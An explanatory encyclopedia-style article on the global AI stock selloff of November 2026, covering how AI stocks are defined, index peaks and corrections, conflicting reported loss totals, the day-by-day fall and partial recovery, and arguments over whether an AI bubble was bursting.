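# The global AI stock selloff of November 2026

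## The AI share boom and how market losses are counted

The global AI stock selloff of November 2026 was a steep fall in the share prices of companies that depend on spending on artificial intelligence. US share indexes reached record highs on 6 October. By the close on 20 November, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, was 11.6% below its record. The fall was worldwide. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reported drops of more than 5% that day in the main Japanese and South Korean indexes. US shares won back part of the loss on 23 November. Investors and economists still disagree about the cause. Some think a bubble is bursting, and some see an ordinary setback in a sound boom. Others blame high interest rates, the US midterm elections of 3 November or a leadership crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia.

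### Which companies count as AI stocks

AI stocks are shares of companies whose value depends heavily on AI spending. The best known are the chipmakers Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Broadcom and Micron, which makes memory chips. The group also includes cloud companies that rent out computing power, firms that equip and power data centres, and listed AI developers such as Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November.

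AI stocks are a loosely defined group. Troise and Veiga's account of 20 November includes Corning, which makes optical products, and Bloom Energy, an energy provider. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) adds Caterpillar, better known for bulldozers, because it supplies power equipment to data centres.

MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, has a more formal test. Its *Markets in Focus* (2026) divides AI business into ten components in three layers. The physical layer holds hardware, data-centre infrastructure and energy. The digital layer runs from cloud computing to the development and training of models, and the top layer holds both software and physical applications. MSCI scores every company on each component, using the revenue of its business segments and how much company news covers the subject, and keeps the highest of the ten scores.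 A company strong in just one component therefore counts. Any total for "AI stocks" depends on which companies are included, so a list that includes software applications gives a different total from a list of chipmakers.

AI hardware and software shares did not rise together. MSCI's hardware group gained roughly 106% between the start of 2026 and 22 June, then fell around 20% in five weeks, which still left it about 65% up on the year. Software application shares had lagged before the summer drop but gained about 11% during it.

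### How AI stocks came to weigh so much

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Most large indexes, including the S&P 500, weight companies by market value. OMFIF's *The global market tilt towards AI* (2026), written by a strategist at State Street Investment Management, points out that this design gives more weight to shares that have already gone up. Someone who bought a broad index fund in 2022 and simply held it was much more exposed to AI four years later.

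Nvidia alone made up about 8.5% of the S&P 500's value in early October. Its market value was close to $6 trillion on 6 October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026), and the whole index was then worth roughly $70 trillion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (2026). Nvidia's true weight differs a little, because the S&P 500 leaves out shares that are not available for public trading. At a weight of 8.5%, a 10% fall in Nvidia's price, with every other share unchanged, would have taken nearly 0.9% off the index. Even in late November, after the selloff, the ten largest US companies made up 40% of the index, and eight of the ten were technology companies.

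With weights like these, an index can fall on a day when most of its stocks rise. On 16 July, the S&P 500 lost 0.5% although more of its stocks rose than fell, according to AsiaOne's *Slumping AI stocks drag down markets around the world* (2026).

The tilt was even stronger in Asia and was concentrated in fewer companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for Nvidia and others, was 14.4% of MSCI's emerging-markets index in May 2026. Its shares rose more than 52% in the first part of the year, according to Outlook Business' *ai rally loses steam*. OMFIF reported that Taiwan had overtaken Canada and China in MSCI's index of world shares and was trading places with Britain for third place, and that South Korea outweighed France, Switzerland and Germany. AdvisorAnalyst's *Rethinking Diversification in an AI-Driven World* puts Taiwan and South Korea at nearly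 half of the emerging-markets index, about double their weight in 2020. It attributes the rise to US chip companies moving production to Asia over decades, and to multi-year supply agreements with the hyperscalers, the few largest cloud companies. Forecasters expected those companies' capital spending, which pays for long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, to reach $700 billion in 2026.

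A fund that spread its money across countries could therefore still hold the same bet several times over. The size of the US market adds to this effect. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated in November that US shares made up three-quarters of the value of shares in developed markets.

### Where shares stood at their highs

On 6 October the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93. Two Nasdaq indexes also closed at records that day. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, closed at 27,599.79. The Nasdaq 100, which covers only the exchange's 100 largest non-financial companies, closed at 31,224.47, according to onvista's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). Newspapers tend to call both indexes "the Nasdaq", but their levels and percentage changes are not interchangeable.

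Some investors were already uneasy about how few shares accounted for the rally's gains. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of global equities at the bank UBS, wrote that "the breadth of the rally has narrowed" in remarks that Xinhua quoted the same day. She remained strongly convinced of AI's growth.

Other markets had peaked earlier. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies with less technology in it, was still about 5% below its August high on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). On 19 August, heavy selling of AI shares had pulled down markets in Asia and Europe, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World shares mostly decline, hit by heavy selling of AI-related shares* (2026). These dates are consistent with world markets peaking in August, some weeks before the US record.

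### How to measure a fall

To express a fall as a percentage, subtract the new level from the old one and divide by the old one. For the S&P 500 between 6 October and 20 November:

(7,818.93 − 6,910.39) ÷ 7,818.93 = 908.54 ÷ 7,818.93 = 0.116, or 11.6%.

The size of the fall depends on the starting point. The index briefly touched almost 7,845 during trading on 6 October, and measured from there the fall is 11.9%. To regain its record from 6,910.39, the index needs to rise 13.1%, which is a larger percentage than the fall because the base is now smaller.

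Investors call a fall of at least 10% from a recent high a correction, and a fall of at least 20% a bear market. Both thresholds are conventions. For the S&P 500, they were about 7,037 and 6,255. The index closed above 7,037 on 19 November and below it on 20 November, when its correction began. The Nasdaq Composite had entered a correction two weeks earlier. Its close of 22,617.73 on 20 November was 18% below its level on 6 October, short of a bear market. An index can also cross a threshold during the day and recover before the close, so two accurate reports may differ on whether a bear market has begun.

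To judge whether shares are cheap or expensive, investors use a valuation multiple rather than these percentages: the share price divided by the company's yearly profit (or revenue) per share. A share that costs $100 and earns $4 a year has a multiple of 25. The price can drop because investors expect less profit, or because they will pay less for each dollar of the same profit, and much of the argument about November is over which of the two happened. How expensive shares look also depends on the measure used. MSCI found that before the summer drop, many AI infrastructure companies traded near their highest prices in five years relative to book value (roughly, what a company owns minus what it owes), but much closer to their usual level relative to expected earnings.

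### The "nearly $9 trillion" and other totals

The best-known figure for the selloff is in the headline of Press TV's *Global stock markets lose nearly $9 trillion as AI selloff rattles investors* (2026), which the Iranian state broadcaster published on 21 November. Neither the headline nor the summary beneath it identifies who calculated the figure, which markets it covers or the date it starts from. The currency is presumably the US dollar.

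Better-documented figures allow a rough check of the $9 trillion. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the S&P 500's loss between 6 October and 20 November at about $8 trillion, which agrees with 11.6% of $70 trillion. If the $9 trillion were also counted from 6 October, all other shares in the world would have lost only $1 trillion, which is hard to believe after the falls in Asia. A start in August fits better, because the S&P 500 was lower then than at its October record, so it would account for less of the total and other countries for more.

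A second check gives less support to the figure of "nearly $9 trillion". *ગ્લોબલ માર્કેટમાં ક્રેશ* (Thakur, 2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Gujarat Samachar, put world losses at $7.12 trillion for October alone. Most of the S&P 500's fall came later. On 4 November the index was less than 2% below its record, and between then and 20 November it lost about $7 trillion. Together, these losses come to about $14 trillion. Either world markets regained several trillion dollars around the start of November, or the two counts cover different markets. "Nearly $9 trillion" is therefore a fair indication of scale, but not a reliable precise total.

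Reported totals also disagree for 5 November, the worst single day up to then. webindia123's *AI investment fears wipe out $2.5 trillion from US markets* (2026), an Indian agency report that relays CNN, applies the $2.5 trillion to the US stock market. IBTimes UK's *AI Stocks Crash Worldwide* (2026) applies it to technology and AI stocks around the world. A figure of $3.2 trillion, of unclear origin, also circulated. The S&P 500 fell 4.36% that day, a loss of about $3.0 trillion for that index alone, which suggests a total between the two figures.

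*Greatest loss of wealth in history raises AI doubts* (Patrick, 2026) put the Nasdaq's loss at $3.6 trillion. Patrick was writing for an Australian outlet that compared the sum with the value of the Australian stock market, so he may have meant Australian dollars. At 69 US cents to the Australian dollar, his figure would match CNN's almost exactly. The loss could be a record in dollars, as the headline claims, because the market had grown so large, but in percentage terms the S&P 500 had had a worse day as recently as April 2025.

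IBTimes' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026) attributes the $6 trillion figure to MSCI and gives the dates it covers. The article appeared on 16 November, but the count ends on 6 November, so the figure excludes the worst of the fall. The article also mentions $25.3 trillion, which is the amount invested in large companies with direct exposure to AI, not a loss.

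Two other numbers deserve little trust. Ethical journalism (2026), a Substack newsletter, wrote that US shares had "reportedly" lost more than $5 trillion in five sessions, without giving a source. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Stock Market Loses $7.5 Trillion in Worst Streak Since COVID-19* (2026) took its figure from a social-media post by Kalshi, a company that runs betting markets on future events. The post gives no start date for the losses.

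| Loss | Shares counted | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $9 trillion | World markets | Start not given, perhaps August; to 20 November | Press TV |
| About $8 trillion | S&P 500 | 6 October to 20 November | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| $7.12 trillion | World markets | October | Thakur |
| More than $6 trillion | AI stocks worldwide | 30 September to 6 November | IBTimes |
| More than $5 trillion | US shares | Five sessions to 20 November | Ethical journalism |
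| About $2.5 trillion | US shares | 5 November | webindia123 |

These figures overlap, so adding them together would count some losses more than once. Puri (2026), in *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*, reported Nvidia's loss on 6 November, and that loss is also included in the totals for the S&P 500, AI stocks and world markets. A narrower group of stocks can also lose more than a broad index. By 5 November the S&P 500 had lost about $4.2 trillion, less than AI stocks worldwide, because many AI companies are listed in Asia and gains elsewhere in the index offset part of the decline. Regional totals can also cover different periods. Bloomberg's estimate of a $2.4 trillion loss in mainland China is measured from a high in May, long before the American fall began (EconoTimes, 2026, *Bloomberg Estimates $2.4 Trillion Loss in China's Mainland Share-Market Value*).

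### Why lost market value is not destroyed money

Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence, the great majority of which nobody sold that day. When it falls, no cash leaves the economy, because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. Similarly, the S&P 500 regained about $3 trillion on 23 November although investors put in far less than that. An investor's gain or loss depends on the price they paid. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and in its first two days on the market the price touched $115.10 on 19 November and closed at $88.30 the next day. Someone who bought at the top was down 23%, someone who bought at $83 was still ahead, and Anthropic kept the money it had raised. A lower price becomes a real loss for people who have to sell, such as a retired person drawing on savings or an investor who borrowed against shares and must now repay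 the lender. It also hurts companies that planned to pay for data centres by issuing new shares, because each share now brings in less. People who feel poorer may spend less even if they never sell, so a fall in share prices can also affect people who own no shares.

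## How shares fell and partly recovered, October to December 2026

US shares fell slowly in October and very quickly in November. Most of the S&P 500's loss came on 5 November and then over the seven trading days from 12 to 20 November, with a rebound in between. By 1 December the index had regained just over half of its losses, but it fell again on 4 December.

### October: AI stocks fall while most others rise

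Losses were small at first after the record, and on 13 October the S&P 500 closed only 13 points lower than a week earlier. The next day it fell 1.1% to 7,718.94, its worst day since July and its fifth loss in six days, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). New figures showed that inflation had accelerated in September, and investors concluded that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was more likely to raise interest rates. AI stocks pulled the market down most, because higher borrowing costs could slow the building of data centres. The Nasdaq Composite lost 1.9% and the Dow only 0.1%.

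The gap between AI stocks and the rest widened over the following week. On 20 October nine of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose and the Dow gained 1%, but the Nasdaq Composite fell slightly. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed on upbeat earnings* (2026) quotes Patrick Ryan of Madison Investments, who described investors as "rotating out of those [AI] stocks" and into areas that had done better recently, meaning that they were moving money between groups of shares without leaving the stock market.

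On 22 October the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.6% and the S&P 500 fell 1.2%, a slightly worse day than the 14th, but most US stocks rose, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). Since 6 October, the Nasdaq Composite had fallen 5.8% and the S&P 500 had fallen 2.0%, while the Dow had risen 2.6%. These two weeks are better described as a rotation than a general selloff, which would have pulled the Dow down too.

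The S&P 500 ended October at about 7,580, roughly 3% below its record.

### The election and the fall of 5 November

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. Stocks initially rallied in response, and on 4 November the S&P 500 closed at about 7,689 and the Dow above 53,300. Treasury yields, the yearly returns on US government bonds, dropped sharply that week, partly because investors hoped a divided government would add less to the national debt. AI stocks did not rise with the rest of the market, and Nvidia fell 3.2%.

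The big fall came a day later, on 5 November. In early trading the market was mixed, with chip companies down and some other shares up on good profits, according to Newsday's *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026). By early afternoon in New York, Scripps News reported in *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) that losses in data-centre stocks were overwhelming the whole market. At the close the S&P 500 was down 4.4% at 7,353.73 and the Nasdaq 100 was down 6.4%. Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, gives a fall of 5% for "the Nasdaq", presumably the broader Nasdaq Composite, and connects the selling to fears that the election winners would restrict AI and data centres.

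Other shares fell as well this time. The Dow lost more than 1,800 points and closed at 51,523.06, within two points of its level on 6 October, erasing in one session everything it had gained during the rotation. Euronews' *Global stock rout deepens* (2026) called the day the worst sell-off in US chip stocks since 2020 and put the loss in the market value of S&P 500 companies at $2.9 trillion, a one-day record. The Nasdaq Composite finished at 24,314.99, 11.9% below its high and its first close in a correction. The S&P 500 finished 5.9% below its high.

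### The rebound to 11 November

US shares steadied on 6 November, although the selling had reached Asia by then. The S&P 500 rose 0.3% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.1%, but the Dow fell 0.5%. According to AsiaOne's *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026), more stocks in the S&P 500 fell than rose, so AI stocks were supporting an otherwise weak market, a brief reversal of October's pattern. IREN, a data-centre company, jumped 20% after beating analysts' forecasts. Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, gained 8.2% after announcing plans to buy back up to $25 billion of its own shares. The S&P 500 still lost 2.7% over the week, its worst since April 2025.

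The rebound lasted until Wednesday 11 November. That day the S&P 500 rose 1.3%, recovering nearly all of the previous week's losses (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips over the cloud, gained 24.7%.

The index then fell again on both remaining days of that week, but it closed on 13 November at 7,561.67, only 3.3% below its record. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 25,136.27, 8.9% below its high. Investors looking only at these closing levels could reasonably have thought the worst was over.

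### The week of 16 to 20 November

The S&P 500 fell 3.1% from Monday to Wednesday and another 2.0% on Thursday 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. More than 90% of the stocks in the index fell that day, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

Losses over those four days were similar across the market. The S&P 500 fell 5.1%, the Nasdaq Composite 5.0%, the Dow 6.2% and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, 4.9%. The Dow is a less reliable guide because it weights its 30 members by share price, so a few expensive shares can move it a long way. The Russell 2000 is better evidence. If investors had been selling only AI stocks, small companies should have fallen much less than the Nasdaq Composite, so for most of this week the selling was broader than the phrase "AI selloff" suggests.

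On Friday 20 November, AI stocks fell much further than the rest of the market after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounting. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 1,261.47 points, or 5.28%, to 22,617.73. The S&P 500 fell 265.44 points, or 3.70%, to 6,910.39, and the Dow 1.93% to 48,147.33. Technology shares in the S&P 500 lost 7.11%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026).

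Chipmakers fared worst. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, fell 10.7% on Friday after losing about 7% earlier in the week, for a weekly loss of 17.1%. AMD fell 13.3%, Micron 13.9% and Broadcom 12.1%. Suppliers to data centres fell about as far, with Corning down 10.9% and Bloom Energy down 15.3%.

Xinhua reported that ten of eleven sectors fell and only consumer staples (food and household goods) rose, while Troise and Veiga wrote that most stocks outside technology gained. These reports can both be right because companies with a higher market value have more effect on a sector's result. The sector for non-essential consumer goods, which includes Amazon and Tesla, fell 3.5%, although the homebuilder Lennar, in the same sector, rose 1%.

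The fall carried several indexes across the usual thresholds:

- The S&P 500 closed 11.6% below its record, its first correction since March 2025.
- The Dow closed in a correction too, measured from its high in August.
- The Nasdaq 100 was in a bear market at one point, 20% below its high of 6 October, but it closed above that level.
- The Nasdaq Composite ended 18.1% below its high. A further drop of 2.4% would have put it in a bear market at the close.

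Friday was also the S&P 500's seventh loss in a row, its longest losing run since the pandemic began in 2020. The index's gain for the year had shrunk from 14.2% on 6 October to 0.9%. The Nasdaq Composite had gone from a gain of 18.7% to a loss of 2.7%.

Investors' fear also showed in the prices of options, which are contracts that can protect against market swings. The Cboe Volatility Index uses these prices to measure how large a swing in the S&P 500 investors expect over the next 30 days. It rose more than 30% at one point on Friday to its highest level in 52 weeks. That period does not include the tariff panic of April 2025, so investors were not necessarily more frightened than they had been then.

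Investors also bought government bonds. A Treasury bond pays fixed interest, so its yield falls when buyers push up its price. The ten-year yield closed at about 5.05% on Thursday, touched 4.91% on Friday and ended that day near 4.93%. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond by a little under 1%. Traders still thought a rate rise in December nearly certain, so lower expectations for the Federal Reserve's next move cannot explain the fall. Besides the flight to safety, lower expected inflation may have contributed, because it makes a fixed payment worth more. A University of Michigan survey published on Friday found that consumers expected prices to rise 3.7% over the coming year, down from 4.7% a month before.

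### The worst week since when?

Xinhua wrote that all three main US indexes had their worst week since early April 2025. Troise and Veiga agreed about the S&P 500 but said that the Nasdaq Composite's loss was "just shy of its worst week since March 2020". Most of this disagreement can be resolved by checking the indexes' closing levels.

The S&P 500 lost 8.6% from 13 to 20 November. This was its largest weekly fall since April 2025, not since March 2020, because it lost 9.1% in the week that ended on 4 April 2025, when President Trump's tariffs shook markets.

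The Nasdaq Composite lost 10.0% in one week of the selloff, as it had in a week of April 2025. The two losses are so close that ranking them depends on the second or third decimal place, which is why one report could call the later week the worst since 2020 and another the worst since 2025. It is safest to describe the week as about as bad as the one in April 2025.

Xinhua's date for the Dow looks slightly off. The index lost 8.0% in the November 2026 week and 7.9% in the April 2025 week, so its last clearly worse week was in March 2020. A fall this large is odd for the index with the least technology in it, but it fits the broad selling from Monday to Thursday.

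Some of the comparisons with 2020 that circulated in November were about measures other than weekly losses. The S&P 500's losing run was the longest since 2020, and the one-day fall in chip stocks on 5 November was the worst since 2020.

### The jump of 23 November and the days after

On Monday 23 November the S&P 500 rose 4.73% from its lowest close of the episode, to 7,237.17, after Nvidia unexpectedly reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Nasdaq Composite rose 6.51% to 24,089.56 and the Dow 3.01%. Technology shares in the S&P 500 gained 9.03%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026). The S&P 500 recovered 36% of its loss since 6 October that day and was again less than 10% below its record.

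It was the index's best day since April 2025, when Trump paused most of his tariffs, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears* (2026) had earlier called it the best day in more than two years, which overlooks the April 2025 rally.

AI stocks fell again the next day, 24 November. The Nasdaq Composite lost 1.5% and the S&P 500 lost 0.5%, while the Dow rose 0.9%. *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (Choe, 2026) noted that much of the rest of Wall Street gained that day. AI stocks and the rest of the market had also diverged in October.

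The S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% during trading on Wednesday 25 November, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). That put it near 6,970, almost 11% below its record. Investors faced a worrying inflation report and Trump's plans to escalate the trade war. The index recovered most of the loss by the close, ending down 0.3% at 7,182.78.

US markets closed on Thursday for Thanksgiving and opened for half a day on Friday 27 November. The S&P 500 rose 1.6% on Friday to 7,297.49, and four out of five of its stocks gained. It rose 5.6% over the week, its best week since April 2025, after its worst week in more than a year and a half.

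The rebound may not have reflected much confidence in AI profits. Andrew Slimmon, a portfolio manager at Morgan Stanley Investment Management, argued that short-term traders had sold so much technology stock that rising prices would force them "to chase back in". Jamie Cox of Harris Financial Group thought the market was so oversold that a bounce was inevitable. Both remarks appear in The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). If they are right, part of the rise came from traders rebuilding positions they had just cut, which is weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind about AI profits. Neither man gave figures on who was buying. Trading on the Friday was also thin, as it usually is after Thanksgiving, so a modest amount of buying could have moved prices a long way.

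### From month-end to the renewed fall of 4 December

The S&P 500 rose again on 30 November, by 0.6% to 7,344.73. It was the first time in three weeks that the index had gained two days in a row, according to Salina Post's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). Anthropic gained 15.9% and Micron 6.7%. On the previous trading day, the index had still been on course for its worst November since 2008. It finished the month about 3% lower than it began, which is an ordinary monthly loss, but it had fallen 10% between 4 and 20 November.

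On 1 December the S&P 500 reached 7,404.20, 5.3% below its record, and had regained 54% of its loss. The Nasdaq Composite had regained only 44% of its loss and stood at 24,800.05, just over 10% below its high. AMD rose 8.4% that day after the robotaxi company Waymo chose its processors. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) quotes the technology analyst Luke Lango, who took the lack of new lows after bad headlines as a sign that "sellers are running out of ammunition".

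The recovery then stalled. On 2 December investors moved money from technology into health care, and the S&P 500 barely changed. The Dow rose again, extending its longest winning streak since May 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). On 3 December the S&P 500 closed at 7,405.98, its highest level since the low of 20 November, but less than two points above its 1 December close.

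On Friday 4 December the S&P 500 lost 1.47% and closed at 7,297.07. The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.37% and the Dow 0.77%. Two reports about AI companies prompted the selling. One was that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report. The other was that OpenAI's annualized revenue, about $50 billion at the end of November, had hardly grown in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) reported that AMD fell 8.0% and Broadcom 7.8%. The software company Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years.

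The losses were narrow, as in October. Technology shares fell more than 3.8%, but five of the eleven sectors avoided a loss. An hour before the close, more stocks in the S&P 500 were rising than falling, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Treasury yields fell again, the ten-year from 5.08% to 5.02%, but this time bond buyers had a reason unrelated to AI. US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected job growth, and traders reduced their bets on rate rises in 2027.

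The S&P 500 ended the week down 0.42 points. It was 6.7% below its record and 5.6% above its November low.

Closing figures for the same day can differ slightly between news reports because some outlets publish preliminary numbers. For example, the Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) gives the Nasdaq Composite's 4 December close as 24,187.18, which is 0.40 points above the level in the table. The percentages are declines from the record closes of 6 October.

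| Date | S&P 500 | Below record | Nasdaq Composite | Below record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7,818.93 | – | 27,599.79 | – |
| 22 October | 7,663.43 | 2.0% | 26,008.86 | 5.8% |
| 5 November | 7,353.73 | 5.9% | 24,314.99 | 11.9% |
| 13 November | 7,561.67 | 3.3% | 25,136.27 | 8.9% |
| 19 November | 7,175.83 | 8.2% | 23,879.20 | 13.5% |
| 20 November | 6,910.39 | 11.6% | 22,617.73 | 18.1% |
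| 23 November | 7,237.17 | 7.4% | 24,089.56 | 12.7% |
| 24 November | 7,201.09 | 7.9% | 23,733.53 | 14.0% |
| 1 December | 7,404.20 | 5.3% | 24,800.05 | 10.1% |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 6.7% | 24,186.78 | 12.4% |

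## The view that an AI bubble is bursting

People who hold this view think that AI share prices had risen far above what future profits could justify, and that investors began to accept this in November. Some analysts had concluded before the selloff that the prices were unjustified. CBS News published *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* in September, before US indexes reached their records.

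The economist and Nobel laureate Paul Krugman put this view most bluntly. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026) compared AI stocks to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and falls only when he looks down. He avoided forecasting AI revenue because he doubted that he understood the technology or the market well enough. He relied instead on the "Buffett indicator", the total market value of US shares divided by GDP. At the end of September it was well above its level at the peak of the dot-com boom, and AI companies accounted for most of its rise over the previous few years.

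Krugman then says that much faster productivity growth could justify such prices, but that US productivity is so far growing only slightly faster than its 20-year average. A shift of income from workers to the owners of capital would also raise profits. Even if both happen, he argues, AI stocks are worth their prices only if AI companies capture the extra profits, and he doubts that they will. Chinese developers already offer most of the performance of the best models at a fraction of the cost. He writes that investors have valued the hyperscalers as future Microsofts, but that these companies may turn out to be more like WorldCom, the telecoms company that went bankrupt in 2002.

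This argument is strong because it holds even if AI is as useful as its developers hope. It is much weaker as an explanation of the November selloff, because the Buffett indicator had been high for some time and Chinese competition was not new. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* found that high valuations predict low returns fairly well over ten years but are useless for predicting them over one. Krugman is less sure of this verdict than he was about the US housing bubble 20 years ago. He published on the morning of 23 November, hours before the market rebounded sharply.

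In *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October, a week after the record, Ruchir Sharma, chairman of Rockefeller International, put more weight on how companies had paid for the boom. 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese version of his essay, lists excesses in valuation, ownership, investment and debt. Technology giants invest in AI companies, which spend the money on the giants' services, so some of the giants' revenue comes from their own investments. Sharma expects leases and other debts that do not appear on balance sheets to add about $3 trillion over ten years. He too thinks the technology is valuable, but expects rising bond yields to end the boom.

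In January, the investment firm GMO (2026) wrote that railways, electricity, radio and the internet each led to euphoria, then over-investment, then a severe market decline. Because this list includes only inventions that were followed by a decline, it cannot show how often inventions were not.

### Lamont's four signs

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor at the University of Chicago, changed his mind about whether there was an AI bubble. In November 2025 he published a post called "A trillion reasons we're not in an AI bubble", and he told Fortune much the same in January 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We’re not in a bubble yet’*). In June, just before the rocket company SpaceX listed its shares, he warned that "the season of chaos is at hand" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*). By 18 November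 he put the chance that the US stock market was already in an AI bubble at 70%.

Lamont defines a bubble as a situation in which prices have gone up and people are buying something that they themselves believe is overvalued. He looks for four signs, which he calls the "four horsemen of the bubble apocalypse".

**Overvaluation.** One of his measures is the Shiller CAPE ratio, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. In January he put it at 40 for US shares, compared with 45 at the dot-com peak and more than 90 in Japan in the late 1980s. He thinks the case for overvaluation strengthened during 2026 because long-term interest rates after inflation rose by about one percentage point. Higher rates make distant profits worth less today, so the same share price is harder to justify. He still calls the market "not absurdly overvalued".

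Lamont already counted bubble beliefs as a sign that was present in January, when he thought the mood was frothy. Beliefs are hard to measure, but by November some were changing. Bank of America's monthly survey found that fund managers had cut their net overweight in technology from 37% to 12%, the biggest one-month cut since June 2006. A cut like that fits a bubble that is ending better than one that is still growing.

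In a bubble, new money pours in, much of it from small investors. Acadian's *Dumb money triumphant* compares two funds that copy small investors' favourite US shares, one based on customers of the American brokerage SoFi and the other on South Korean investors. Over a year, both returned more than twice as much as the broad US market. These returns do not measure how much new money arrived, because small investors could have been buying heavily or could simply have already owned shares that rose.

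One sign of a bubble is issuance, when companies sell large amounts of new shares to the public. This was the only sign missing in January, and Lamont gives it the most weight.

In his January interview, Lamont also said that in the last stage of a bubble the Nasdaq 100 would double in a year, the CAPE ratio would climb towards 80 and fraudulent companies would multiply. The Nasdaq Composite was up only 18.7% for the year at its October record, so if a bubble did burst in November, it burst well before prices reached those extremes. His own record also shows that timing is difficult. In 1996 he produced research arguing that the market was overvalued, and the S&P 500 doubled over the next few years.

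### Why the sale of new shares matters

Company executives know their businesses better than outside investors do, but when asked, they nearly always say that their shares are cheap. Lamont, in *Bubble Watch, Part 1*, proposes watching what they do instead. A company should buy back shares when its executives think they are underpriced, and sell new ones when the executives think they are overpriced or just less underpriced than usual. He admits that the signal is imperfect, since companies also issue shares for other reasons.

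Lamont traces the pattern of companies selling more shares during bubbles back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. In 1999, more than 400 US companies held an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of their shares to the public. In *Waiting for the IPO wave*, Lamont cited the AI boom's "comatose" IPO market and roughly $1 trillion of share buybacks over the previous year as evidence that there was no bubble, "at least not yet".

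US companies switched from buying back shares to selling them, issuing a net $2.4 trillion in the 12 months to 12 November 2026, according to Lamont's count in *‘70% chance’ we're already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They had bought back a net $69 billion in the year to November 2025 and $397 billion the year before. The $1 trillion of buybacks may leave out new shares, which would explain why it is so much larger than the $69 billion. In that case, companies were already close to becoming net sellers when Lamont still saw no bubble.

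The $2.4 trillion figure needs a large correction because Lamont counts newly listed companies at their full market value, and SpaceX alone accounts for $2.2 trillion. SpaceX raised less than 4% of that amount in its IPO, and less than the $81.3 billion Anthropic later raised in the largest IPO in history. Lamont puts total net issuance at 3.1% of the market's value, below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about 0.25% of the market's value.

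That remainder is also concentrated. The "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) issued a net $276 billion of shares, whereas in the year to November 2024 they bought back a net $144 billion. All other US companies except SpaceX must therefore have bought back about $84 billion more than they issued, so most executives were not behaving as if their shares were too expensive.

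Lamont offers two explanations for the giants' share sales. Either "the smart money is selling because the market is overpriced", or the companies need cash to build data centres. Asked which he favoured, he answered, "I'm not sure. Could be both." Meta's plan to raise nearly $98 billion by selling shares to fund AI spending fits the second. The two are hard to separate, because a company that needs cash would rather borrow than sell shares it thinks are cheap. But the giants were already borrowing heavily, as Sharma complains, and a company close to the most debt it is comfortable with may sell shares even if it thinks the price is too low.

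### The Anthropic listing as a test

Lamont gave Fortune some conditions that would move him from 70% to certainty. The first was that the Anthropic IPO "occurs and is a success", and Anthropic listed the next day. Another was a wave of smaller IPOs, about five a week, as in 2021.

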